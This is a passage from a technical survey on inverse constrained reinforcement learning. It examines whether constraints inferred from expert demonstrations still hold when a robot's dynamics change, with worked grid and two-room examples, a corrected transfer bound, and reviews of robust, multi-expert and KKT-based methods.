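Lindner and colleagues avoid estimating the size by restricting the agent to mixtures of what safe experts have done, and they tested this with soft limits and a new transition law. In 10×10 grids with limits on visits to ten cells, moves were random 20 per cent of the time in the source and never in the target. Their method remained safe on average over 100 random grids, while directly copying the experts' policies led to violations. This is better evidence about new dynamics than the test that changed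 only the reward, but the change only removed noise, whereas the slippery grid added it.

They also learned constraints for a simulated car at an intersection with defensive drivers, then tested those constraints with aggressive drivers. The car stayed safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high return. When the program couldn't find a policy within the safe set, it fell back on a controller that stopped the car before the intersection and earned no return.

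## A bound for small changes in the transition law

In the worked examples so far, the dynamics changed noticeably, with a robot failing on the ramp half the time or sliding sideways on one move in ten. If the new transition law is almost the same as the old one, we might reasonably hope that an inferred cost will be almost as good as before. Yue and colleagues try to prove this in Theorem 5.7, adapting Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 result about rewards. The idea is sound, but the printed theorem contains errors, and a corrected version is informative only if the inferred cost is already nearly perfect.

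### Scoring an inferred cost

The theorem concerns optimality, not safety. Yue and colleagues ask how well an inferred cost accounts for what a good expert would do in the target. They score a policy π by its penalised reward plus a bonus for randomness:

J(c, π) = Σ ρ(s,a) [r'(s,a) − λ'c(s,a)] + τ × (average entropy of π)

Here r' and λ' are the target's reward and multiplier, ρ is the policy's occupancy measure, and τ is the weight of the entropy bonus. Let π* be the policy with the best score under the true cost c. The inferred cost ĉ is ε-transferable if π* also scores within ε of the best under ĉ:

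max over π of J(ĉ, π) − J(ĉ, π*) ≤ ε

(This ε is a tolerance and has nothing to do with the cost threshold, which is called the budget below.)

For rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the gap in the opposite direction. They take the policy that is best under the learned reward and measure how much it loses under the true one, which is what an engineer would want to know.

The gap can differ greatly between the two directions. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal rewards, one of which carries a true penalty of 2 that the inferred cost omits. With τ = 0.1, the expert almost never takes the penalised action. Under the inferred cost, the expert falls short only because its choices are too predictable, so the gap is 0.07. An agent trained on the inferred cost takes the penalised action half the time and loses 0.93 under the true cost. The inequality behind the theorem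 bounds both gaps, so a correct version of the theorem would cover the more useful one too.

### The angle between two transition laws

Under a transition law P, adding a potential shaping term (E − γP)V to the reward does not change the ranking of policies. These terms form the subspace im(E − γP), which has as many dimensions as there are states. The angle between this subspace and the corresponding one for a new law determines how much of an old shaping term still has no effect on the ranking.

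Principal angles measure the tilt between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already picked, until none are left. The last angle is the largest, θ. To compute the angles, one finds an orthonormal basis for each subspace and multiplies the transpose of one basis matrix by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the angles.

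Two rooms, A and B, are enough for an example. A robot starts in either with equal probability and can stay or go to the other room. In the source, both actions always work. In the target, going from A to B works with probability q, and otherwise the robot stays in A. With γ = 0.7, V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 1, the shaping term is

| Stay in A | Go from A | Stay in B | Go from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7q | 0.3 | 1 |

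Setting V to 1 in both rooms gives 0.3 everywhere, so constants belong to the subspace under every law and the smallest principal angle is always zero. The largest, θ, is the angle between the source's and target's shaping terms after subtracting each one's mean. The resulting vectors are (−0.15, −0.85, 0.15, 0.85) for q = 1 and (−0.1675, −0.7975, 0.1325, 0.8325) for q = 0.9. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.9995, so θ is 1.8 degrees. It is 10.5 degrees at q = 0.5 and 26 degrees if the door is jammed shut.

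Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that sin θ is at most γ/(1 − γ) times √(S/A) times the spectral norm of P − P', where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Similar laws therefore always have a small angle. For q = 0.9 the bound is 0.33, about eleven times the true value of 0.031, so calculating the angle directly is better when both laws are known.

### From the source to the target

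Theorem 5.7 assumes that the true cost is the same in both environments and that every policy visits every feasible state with at least some minimum frequency, ρ_min. A state is feasible if at least one action there costs nothing. Let ε₁ be the gap under the source's transition law. Yue and colleagues conclude that ĉ is ε-transferable to the target with

ε = (2/η) × max{ d² sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/σ }

where d is the distance between the true and inferred costs after removing the best-fitting shaping term under the target law. The constants η and σ come from the reward paper.

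The source gap combines the old dynamics with the target's reward and multiplier, and nobody has observed an expert under that combination. This matters little, because the reward cancels in the proof's comparison of r' − λ'c with r' − λ'ĉ. An engineer could instead use the gap under the source's own reward and multiplier λ, then multiply the resulting distance by λ'/λ.

The proof relies on an inequality that relates gaps to distances. If "distance" means the distance between the two penalised rewards after removing shaping, then

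(σ/2) × distance² ≤ gap ≤ distance² / (2η)

The left half implies that if the source gap is at most ε₁, the distance under the source law is at most √(2ε₁/σ).

The next step replaces the source's shaping subspace with the target's. Some of the difference between the costs may be a shaping term under the old law that no longer cancels under the new one. What fails to cancel is at most sin θ times the plain distance between the penalised rewards, with no shaping removed. The distance under the target law is therefore at most

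λ'‖c − ĉ‖ sin θ + √(2ε₁/σ)

The right half of the inequality converts this back into a gap. Since (a + b)² is never more than four times the larger of a² and b², the result is

ε = (2/η) × max{ λ'²‖c − ĉ‖² sin²θ, 2ε₁/σ }

The theorem on rewards has the same form, with the largest distance between any two candidate rewards in place of λ'‖c − ĉ‖.

### Where the printed version goes wrong

The printed bound differs from this one in three places. One is that it halves the angle term, which the derivation doesn't justify. If a is the angle part of the distance and b is the source part, the last step would need (a + b)² to be at most the larger of 2a² and 4b². This is false whenever b is between about 0.41a and a, where the left side can be up to 46 per cent larger. The theorem on rewards doesn't have this factor of one half.

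The multiplier λ' is also missing from the bound. The two penalised rewards differ by λ'(c − ĉ), so a multiplier of 10 makes the angle term a hundred times larger.

The most serious error is in d. The step from one subspace to the other needs the plain distance, but Yue and colleagues use the distance that remains after removing shaping under the target law, which is the quantity the step is supposed to bound. If the source gap is zero and the multiplier is 1, their inequality becomes d ≤ d sin θ, which requires d to be zero unless θ is 90 degrees. A cost that fits the source perfectly would then transfer perfectly to almost any target, which the lobby and ramp examples have already ruled out.

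The two rooms provide a counterexample to the theorem itself. Let the true cost be 0.7 for each attempt to go from A to B. Let the inferred cost be 0.3 for each step spent staying in B and 1 for leaving B. In the source, these differ by exactly the shaping term above, so the source gap is zero. In the target, a failed attempt has a true cost of 0.7 but no inferred cost. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each attempt also earns a reward of 0.7 and the multiplier is 1. The expert then has no preference and chooses at random. With τ = 0.1, the results are:

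| Chance that going from A works | Largest angle | Actual gap | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.17° | 0.000017 | 0.00000009 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 1.8° | 0.0018 | 0.0010 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 10.5° | 0.055 | 1.2 | 77 |

The theorem is false as printed, because the actual gap exceeds the printed bound in the first two rows, by a factor of about 200 when the door works 99 per cent of the time. For small angles, the printed bound shrinks with the fourth power of the angle while the actual gap shrinks only with the square, so the error is worst for the small changes that the theorem is meant to cover.

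### Putting numbers into the corrected bound

The corrected bound holds in every row, but it is very loose. No gap in this problem can exceed about 1.8, so a bound of 2.2 gives no information, even though the inferred cost fitted the source perfectly and the door fails only one time in ten.

Much of the looseness comes from dividing by η, which equals τρ_min(1 − γ)². In the two rooms, ρ_min is 0.15, so η is 0.00135. The bound is looser in larger problems because ρ_min can be smaller. In the grid with ten cells and four actions, if the robot starts in each cell equally often, ρ_min is only guaranteed to be at least 0.03. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the multiplier is 1, the angle would have to be about a thirtieth of a degree to guarantee a gap below 0.1 for any such pair of costs.

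A cruder inequality in the same paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour works better here. It limits the gap to twice the distance and doesn't involve η. Using it for the last step of the proof gives bounds of 0.0075, 0.077 and 0.46 for the three rows of the table. These are still well above the actual gaps, but all three are informative.

The source term is a harder problem. With Shannon entropy, the formula for its constant is

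σ = ρ_min (1 − τ/2D) exp(−2RH/τ) / (D S A^(2+H))

where H = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest absolute value that a penalised reward can take, and D is the largest distance between two penalised rewards. For R = 1, γ = 0.7 and τ = 0.1, the exponential is about 10⁻²⁹. In the two rooms, this makes σ about 5 × 10⁻³³. To guarantee a target gap of 0.1, the source gap would have to be below 2 × 10⁻³⁷, even if the dynamics hadn't changed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have an algorithm for learning rewards whose demonstrations grow in number with the inverse square of the source gap. At that rate, a gap this small would take more than 10⁷³ demonstrations.

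Other plausible settings don't rescue the bound:

| Change from R = 1, γ = 0.7, τ = 0.1 | Exponential factor |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻²⁹ |
| γ = 0.9 | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| R = 10 | 10⁻²⁹⁰ |
| τ = 1 | 0.001 |

A large multiplier raises R, so the bound gets worse as the constraint gets stricter. Only a large τ improves the bound much, but a large τ describes a very erratic expert. At τ = 1, an expert choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1 picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time, and the source gap would still have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

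Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. They also show that using Tsallis entropy as the regulariser instead removes the exponential. With the same settings in the two rooms, the source gap would then have to be about 10⁻¹³, which is still far too small to establish from recordings.

Part of the exponential reflects a real difficulty, though. Suppose the expert again chooses between two equally rewarded actions, but the true penalty is 2 and the inferred one is 1. The expert almost never takes the penalised action under either penalty, so the source gap is only 0.0000045. The inferred penalty can therefore be half the true one even when the source gap is too small to measure. The detour example had the same ambiguity, because the detour couldn't show whether the shortcut's penalty was 0.81 or 100.

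At other points the worst-case constant is far too pessimistic. In the two-room target with q = 0.9, the ratio of the gap to the squared distance corresponds to a σ of about 2.5. Villin and colleagues take advantage of this for rewards with a bound that uses the curvature of the best achievable score at the expert's actual reward, which measures how sensitive the best policy is to errors in each direction. The bound applies only once the reward estimate is close enough to the actual reward that the curvature is similar at both. A version for costs might be much tighter than Theorem 5.7, but a penalty on an action the expert hardly ever takes would still be hard to learn because it would produce little curvature.

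### Assumptions that a delivery robot would break

The visit requirement applies to every policy, including one in which the robot never leaves the mail room. If all trips start there, that policy never reaches the lobby, so ρ_min is zero and the bound is infinite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest starting some trips in every state. They also require visits to all states. Yue and colleagues exempt any state in which every action has a cost, but the constants they borrow were derived for the stronger requirement.

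The entropy bonus conflicts with hard constraints, the setting Yue and colleagues have in mind. Under a finite penalty, an agent that maximises J takes every available action with positive probability, so it will eventually exceed a budget of zero if it can reach a forbidden action. Raising the multiplier makes violations rarer but never impossible, and makes σ exponentially smaller.

The theorem also requires the true cost to stay the same when the transition law changes. It can therefore apply to a cost on a cell, but not to a cost on the actions that lead into that cell, because a new law can change which actions lead there.

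Even with a soft constraint, the multiplier is a problem. The theorem gives both costs the multiplier that is right for the true cost in the target, but an engineer who knows only the inferred cost can't calculate it. Even with the right multiplier, an agent with a small gap can exceed the budget. In the two rooms with q = 0.9, the multiplier of 1 is correct if the budget is 0.604, which is exactly the cost the expert incurs. An agent that maximises J under the inferred cost attempts the door more often and incurs a cost of 0.722, which is 19 per cent over budget. Its gap is only 0.0018, because the extra reward almost makes up for the extra penalty.

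In practice the agent would adjust the multiplier until its inferred cost met the budget. Even if someone first corrected the budget for the shaping term, the agent would exceed it by 11 per cent, because one attempt in ten fails and the inferred cost doesn't include failed attempts.

For a learned cost to transfer, even an angle of zero between the shaping subspaces isn't enough, because a cost has a budget. The original theorem covers rewards, which have no budget, so the problem doesn't arise there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe two laws under which the next state doesn't depend on the current state or the action. The agent lands in the first of two states 75 per cent of the time under one law and 25 per cent under the other. The shaping subspaces are identical, because switching laws adds the same amount to every shaping term. A learned reward would therefore transfer perfectly,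 even though the dynamics are very different.

Suppose an inferred cost contains the shaping term with V = 0 in the first state and V = 1 in the second, and the budget allows for it. With γ = 0.7, the new law adds 0.35 to the inferred cost of every step, or 1.17 to every policy's total. The ranking of policies under J is unchanged and the gap is still zero, but a policy that exactly met the budget in the source would now appear to exceed it by 1.17. If the shaping term had the opposite sign, the inferred totals would fall by the same amount, and the agent could exceed the true budget while its inferred total stayed within budget.

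## Using more than one set of dynamics

The bound in the previous section assumes an expert observed under a single transition law. A few methods can make an inferred constraint depend less on that law. The program can train against altered dynamics, or an engineer can record experts under several sets of dynamics. The program can also use an explicit model of the dynamics to work out which parts of the expert's behaviour need a constraint to explain them.

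### Training against an opponent

*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that inferred constraints can become unreliable and lead to unsafe movements when the agent is used in an environment that differs from the training environment. Its method adds a second policy, the opponent, whose interference represents errors in the dynamics. The agent and the opponent play a Markov game, in which both players' actions affect the next state. The agent learns a policy that stays safe despite the opponent, and the program adjusts the constraint until the learned policy matches the expert's demonstrations. The method can treat the expert as noisy or as always choosing the best action, and it worked in discrete and continuous environments.

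In the usual form of such a game, the opponent replaces the agent's action a with an action b of its own with some probability κ. For the agent, this is the same as living under the transition law

P'(s'|s,a) = (1 − κ) P(s'|s,a) + κ P(s'|s,b)

An agent that is safe against the worst possible opponent is therefore safe under every law of this form. With κ = 0.1, these laws cover a robot that slides sideways on up to one move in ten. They don't cover the long-legged robot that steps over the forbidden cell, because no action in the source moves a robot two cells. In the braking example, the strong car's average deceleration would fall to the weak car's only if the opponent replaced full braking with coasting 60 per cent of the time.

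A policy can be robust even if the constraint behind it is not. In the grid with a limit of 0.8, inferring a cost of 0.85 for the shortcut instead of 1 let the robot break the limit once the move succeeded only 90 per cent of the time. An agent that plans for the worst opponent would still take the detour, because the opponent maximises the shortcut's cost by letting the move succeed. But if an engineer reused only the inferred cost to train an ordinary agent, that agent would break the limit again.

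To prevent this, the inferred cost must be high enough to keep an ordinary agent on the detour at every success rate the opponent can produce. With κ = 0.1, it must exceed 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. This doesn't protect against success rates outside the opponent's range. With an inferred cost of 0.89 and a success rate of 89 per cent, the robot takes the shortcut again, at a true cost of 0.89.

If the constraint is known and only the dynamics are uncertain, a robust policy is enough. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) looks for one that earns a high reward and still satisfies the constraint when the model is wrong.

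Hard constraints work poorly against an opponent of this kind. The expert's detour runs next to the forbidden cell at two points, (0,1) and (1,2), so an opponent that replaces one move in ten can push the robot into that cell with a probability of at least 19 per cent. A threshold of zero would forbid the expert's own route, and the robust policy could never match it. A weaker opponent makes the probability smaller but not zero, so the program has to allow some positive threshold.

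Viano, Huang and colleagues had already studied dynamics mismatch for rewards in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021). They proved a tight upper bound on how much performance the learner loses, based on the ℓ1 distance between the expert's dynamics and the learner's. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each next state. They also built a robust algorithm that performed more stably under mismatch than the standard algorithm.

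A standard calculation gives a similar bound for costs. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the two laws are never more than δ apart in this distance, a policy's total cost changes by at most

γδ / (2(1 − γ)²)

Replacing one move in ten gives a δ of up to 0.2. At γ = 0.7 the bound is then 0.78, about twice the grid's budget of 0.392. The bound guarantees a change below a tenth of that budget only if no more than about one move in 200 is replaced. At γ = 0.99 with the same δ, the bound is useless because it is 990, and no total can exceed 100.

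### What a second expert reveals about a reward

Observing experts under more than one set of dynamics can remove ambiguity about the reward. If two noisily optimal experts share a reward but act under different dynamics, the inferred reward can differ from the true one only by a term that is a shaping term under both.

The rank condition in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the number 2n − 1 because each transition law has n independent shaping terms, one per state, and constants belong to both sets. Together, the two sets span at most 2n − 1 dimensions. If they span that many, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant.

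The two rooms from the previous section meet the condition. Suppose the door from A to B always works under one law and works with probability q under the other, and that potentials V and V' give the same shaping term under the two laws. The terms for staying in a room are 0.3V and 0.3V', so V and V' must be equal. The terms for taking the door from A then match only if V(B) = qV(B) + (1 − q)V(A). If q is below 1, V must be the same in both rooms, so only a constant is left.

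Even q = 0.99 is enough if the program knows both experts' policies exactly. If it has only recorded trips, it would have to detect the tiny difference between an expert with a perfect door and one whose door sticks one time in a hundred. The rank condition doesn't give the number of recordings needed for that.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin and colleagues study this question for cases where changing the environment is easy but collecting demonstrations is hard. A robotics lab, for instance, can change the friction or mass of an object quickly, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In each round, their program picks one set of dynamics from a fixed list and records the expert acting under it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the program is given the expert's noise level.

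The program chooses dynamics based on the curvature from the previous section. A few demonstrations are enough to measure the reward where the curvature is high, but no number of demonstrations under those dynamics will help where it is zero. The program first cycles through the whole list of dynamics until its estimate is reliable, then always picks the dynamics expected to give the most information in the directions where it has the least.

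Suppose the program runs n rounds with m recordings in each. Villin and colleagues prove that, in the worst of the listed dynamics, an agent trained on the learned reward loses at most about

d* d / (nm)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of reward directions that the listed dynamics can reveal between them, and d* compares the noise in the demonstrations with the information they carry. The length of the list doesn't appear. In the corresponding bound for simply cycling through the list, the number of dynamics takes the place of d. The guarantee requires that the warm-up uses at most half of the rounds and that m isn't too large.

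For dynamics that aren't on the list, the bound has an extra term for the directions that no listed dynamics reveal. More demonstrations can't reduce this term, so deciding which dynamics to list matters as much as choosing among them afterward.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with losses multiplied by 100.

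| Method | Available dynamics equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied under one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using several dynamics at all. Choosing among them matters when some are nearly identical, because cycling through them then wastes demonstrations. The proof relies on the warm-up, but the program did slightly better without it. The required warm-up length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues simply set it to a third of the budget.

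In the last two rows, the reward learned under one set of dynamics transferred worse than the copied policy, which is evidence against learning from a single environment.

In a second test, the list contained 100 mazes with the same start and the same rewards at three goal cells. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the noisy expert wanders at random, which shows that ordinary cells are all worth the same.

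### Intersecting forbidden sets

There is much less work of this kind on constraints. Liu and colleagues point out that recordings from one road may mix trucks, vans and cars, but the multi-expert settings they define cover experts with different rewards, experts with different constraints, and experts who act at the same time. None covers experts who obey the same constraint under different dynamics. One method they describe sorts unlabelled recordings by type of agent and infers a separate constraint for each type. Given recordings of drivers who obey the same constraint but have strong or weak brakes, it would probably infer two different constraints.

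For hard constraints, a natural proposal is to infer a forbidden set under each transition law and take the intersection of these sets. If each set is the expert's own BRT, as in Qadri and colleagues' theorem, then each contains the failure set. The intersection therefore contains it too, which makes it sufficient. The intersection is also never more restrictive than any of the individual sets.

With the two braking cars, however, intersecting the sets doesn't help. At 10 m/s, the strong car's set contains every position closer than 10 metres to the wall, and the weak car's contains every position closer than 25. The strong car's set lies inside the weak car's at every speed, so the intersection is just the strong car's set. Recordings of the weak car, or of more cars with weak brakes, therefore add no information. When the sets are nested, an engineer needs to record only the most agile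 expert available.

A better pair has sets that aren't nested, such as a car that can only brake and a car that can only swerve round a post. At 10 m/s, the braking car needs 10 metres to avoid the post and the swerving car needs 7. At 3 m/s, they need 0.9 and 2.1 metres. The intersection forbids only being closer than the smaller distance at each speed, so it is less restrictive than either set. But it still forbids being 5 metres from the post at 10 m/s, even though the car hasn't hit anything. The intersection equals the failure set only if, from every state outside the failure set, at least one of the experts could have stayed safe.

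Experts with opposite weaknesses can meet this condition. For example, suppose a conveyor belt has a pit halfway along and a safe platform at each end, and a robot on it moves more slowly than the belt. When the belt runs to the right, a robot anywhere on it to the left of the pit will fall in, so the inferred set covers the left half of the belt and the pit. When the belt runs to the left, the set covers the right half and the pit. The two sets share only the pit. Both can come from the same robot, since reversing the belt changes the dynamics.

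However, if even one learned set wrongly omits a forbidden state, the intersection omits it too. Suppose each of ten sets wrongly omits a given forbidden state 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The intersection then omits it 18 per cent of the time. If the program treated a state as allowed only when at least two sets omitted it, that figure would fall to 1.6 per cent. But with only two experts, that rule gives the union of their sets, which for the braking cars is the weak car's set.

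A program can also leave out a forbidden cell without making a mistake. In the grid with a second forbidden cell, y, the original floor gives the program a reason to forbid (0,2) but not y. After someone rebuilds the floor so that going up from (0,1) leads to y, a new expert's detour gives the program a reason to forbid y but not (0,2). The intersection of {(0,2)} and {y} is empty and so permits everything, whereas the union correctly forbids both cells.

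Whether to intersect or unite the learned sets depends on why a state is missing from one of them. Under the assumptions of Qadri and colleagues' theorem, the program forbids every state the expert avoids, so a missing state is one the expert entered safely. The search by Scobee and Sastry forbids only what is needed to explain the behaviour, so a state can be missing because nobody had any reason to go there.

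Combining the evidence behind the sets would be safer than combining the sets themselves. If all the experts obey the same hard rule about states, a visit by any of them shows that a state is allowed. When an expert passes up a more rewarding route, at least one state on that route must be forbidden, and visits by other experts can narrow down which. The remaining states stay unknown, and a cautious engineer would keep the agent out of them.

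### A second law for a limited budget

With a soft constraint, the program also needs the sizes of the costs, and the rank condition for rewards isn't quite enough. A noisy expert's behaviour determines the penalised reward r − λc up to shaping, but the multiplier λ is unknown and differs between sets of dynamics.

In the two rooms, the true cost was 0.7 for each attempt to go from A to B, and the wrong cost was 0.3 for each step spent staying in B and 1 for leaving it. Adding a second expert, whose door works 90 per cent of the time, doesn't rule out the wrong cost. The wrong cost explains both experts perfectly if the program uses the right multiplier for the first door and one that is a ninth too high for the second.

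If both experts use up the same true budget of 0.604, their totals under the wrong cost are 1.104 and 1.044. No single limit matches both totals, so a program can reject the wrong cost if it is given that the experts share a budget.

New dynamics can also reveal how large a cost is when an expert refuses to incur it. In the grid with a limited budget, the detour showed only that the shortcut's cost was above 0.8. An expert who never randomises will take the shortcut if its cost multiplied by its chance of success is at most 0.8. An engineer who can make the move less reliable can therefore bracket the cost by watching what the expert does:

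| Chance that the move succeeds | Expert's choice | What this shows about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Detour | Above 0.8 |
| 50% | Shortcut | At most 1.6 |
| 75% | Shortcut | At most 1.07 |
| 87.5% | Detour | Above 0.91 |
| 81.25% | Detour | Above 0.98 |

Four changes to the dynamics narrow the possible range of the cost to between 0.98 and 1.07. If the program uses 1.07, the inferred cost is at least as large as the true one, and the constraint is sufficient in this grid under every transition law. If the true cost were 100, though, the expert would keep refusing until the success rate fell to 0.8 per cent.

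As with Villin and colleagues' unsolvable mazes, the useful environments are chosen for what they reveal and may be poor places to do the task. The approach requires an expert who knows the new success rate and adapts to it.

### Letting a model account for the dynamics

Varying the dynamics isn't always possible. A program with recordings from only one environment can instead use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that any locally best solution of a constrained problem must satisfy under mild assumptions. Suppose the expert's states x and controls u follow x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), and the rule is that c(x_t, u_t) ≤ 0 at every step. The program forms

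L = −Σ r(x_t, u_t) + Σ ν_t (x_{t+1} − f(x_t, u_t)) + Σ λ_t c(x_t, u_t)

and looks for a constraint c and multipliers ν and λ that make the gradient of L zero along the demonstrations. The multiplier λ_t can't be negative, and it can be positive only where c is exactly zero, at the edge of what the rule allows. The multiplier ν_t belongs to the dynamics. It can have either sign, and it passes the consequences of later steps back to earlier ones.

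Suppose two drivers want to get close to a wall quickly, but must stay at least 1 metre away. At 10 m/s, the driver with strong brakes starts braking 11 metres from the wall, and the driver with weak brakes starts at 26 metres. Given each car's dynamics and braking limit, and a rule of the form "distance at least θ", a program finds θ = 1 for both. ν and the braking limit account for the early braking, and λ for the distance rule is positive only where the cars stop.

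This depends on the form of the rule. If the program could also choose "distance at least 1 + v²/2a", with a free value of a, each car's margin would explain its driving just as well, because avoiding the failure set and avoiding the BRT lead to the same behaviour. A model of the dynamics therefore keeps the car's limits out of the rule only if the rule's form cannot express them.

The program also needs the braking limit, because a driver who never brakes harder than 2 m/s² may have weak brakes or may be following a rule about comfort. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses an expert's near-optimality to improve an estimate of the dynamics rather than to infer a rule. If the same recordings are used to infer both the dynamics and the rule, an error in one may lead to a compensating error in the other.

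### Inference with learned dynamics

Zhang and colleagues use KKT conditions in their 2026 method, with a neural network in place of f. In the simpler version, the user supplies the form of the rule and the program estimates a single number from one recorded run per robot. They also tested an earlier method, which needs additional, possibly unsafe recordings, on two of the four robots.

| Robot | True value | KKT with learned dynamics | Earlier method |
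|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, furthest position back | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant, furthest position back | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |
| Swimmer, squared radius of obstacle | 0.04 | 0.048 | – |
| Quadcopter, squared radius of obstacle | 64 | 64 | – |

The two values for the Ant are off by about the same amount, but −2.05 is too restrictive, while −3.99 would let the robot go almost a full unit too far.

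If the form of the rule is unknown, a second neural network represents c, and the program needs examples of unsafe behaviour. It creates them by taking 24 steps of a demonstration, changing the controls at random and predicting the result with the learned dynamics. If the altered run would earn more reward than the expert's, counting the estimated value of the state where it ends, the program labels it unsafe. This is valid if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, because an optimal expert would have chosen any better run that was allowed. In tests on five simulated robots, 92 to 100 per cent of the runs labelled unsafe for each robot broke the true rule somewhere. Agents trained with the resulting constraints committed 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than agents trained with constraints from the earlier method.

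This version weakens the separation between rule and dynamics by treating each transition separately. The full KKT conditions link every step to the next through ν, so a danger at the wall can explain braking 25 metres earlier. Zhang and colleagues dropped this link because training with the full conditions was numerically unstable or led to very low rewards.

The program also raises the average cost over each unsafe run, including the steps before the violation. For a one-legged hopping robot, 8 per cent of the selected runs broke the rule at the first step and 72 per cent at the last. A quarter of all the states in these runs were allowed. If the program marks these allowed states as unsafe, the learned constraint may include some margin specific to that robot, as a BRT does.

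Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a rule of known form, a small error in the dynamics model shifts the estimate roughly in proportion, provided that the same constraints stay active. This result concerns errors in modeling the source environment, which supplied the demonstrations. They tested every constraint in that same environment, so their experiments don't show whether the constraints hold under new dynamics.

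*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to video. The program tracks a few points on each object, learns how the points move, and uses KKT conditions to find limits on the distances and angles between them. It takes the limits on the controls as known rather than inferring them. In a simulated car task, it estimated the clearance from an obstacle to within 1.1 centimetres, and all 1,000 planned routes respected the inferred limit and avoided the obstacle.

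Qiu and colleagues also bound the error in the inferred limits. One part of the bound comes from misplaced points. The other comes from the learned dynamics and grows with the error in the model's derivatives and with the size of ν. In a rope example, the two parts together widened the required clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 centimetres. The rope's true dynamics weren't available, so they picked the constants in the dynamics part for illustration, and the example doesn't show how large that part actually is.

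Their last two tasks come closest to a test under new dynamics. The program learned limits from videos of a person pouring from a cup and placing a hammer on a shelf. The videos didn't record any controls, so the program modelled the hand as able to move in any direction at any chosen speed. A KUKA robot arm then did each task five times and stayed within the learned limits every time. However, an arm with a one in four chance of failing each trial would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten. The limits also concerned only the positions and angles of the objects, which are defined the same way whether a hand or a robot arm holds them.
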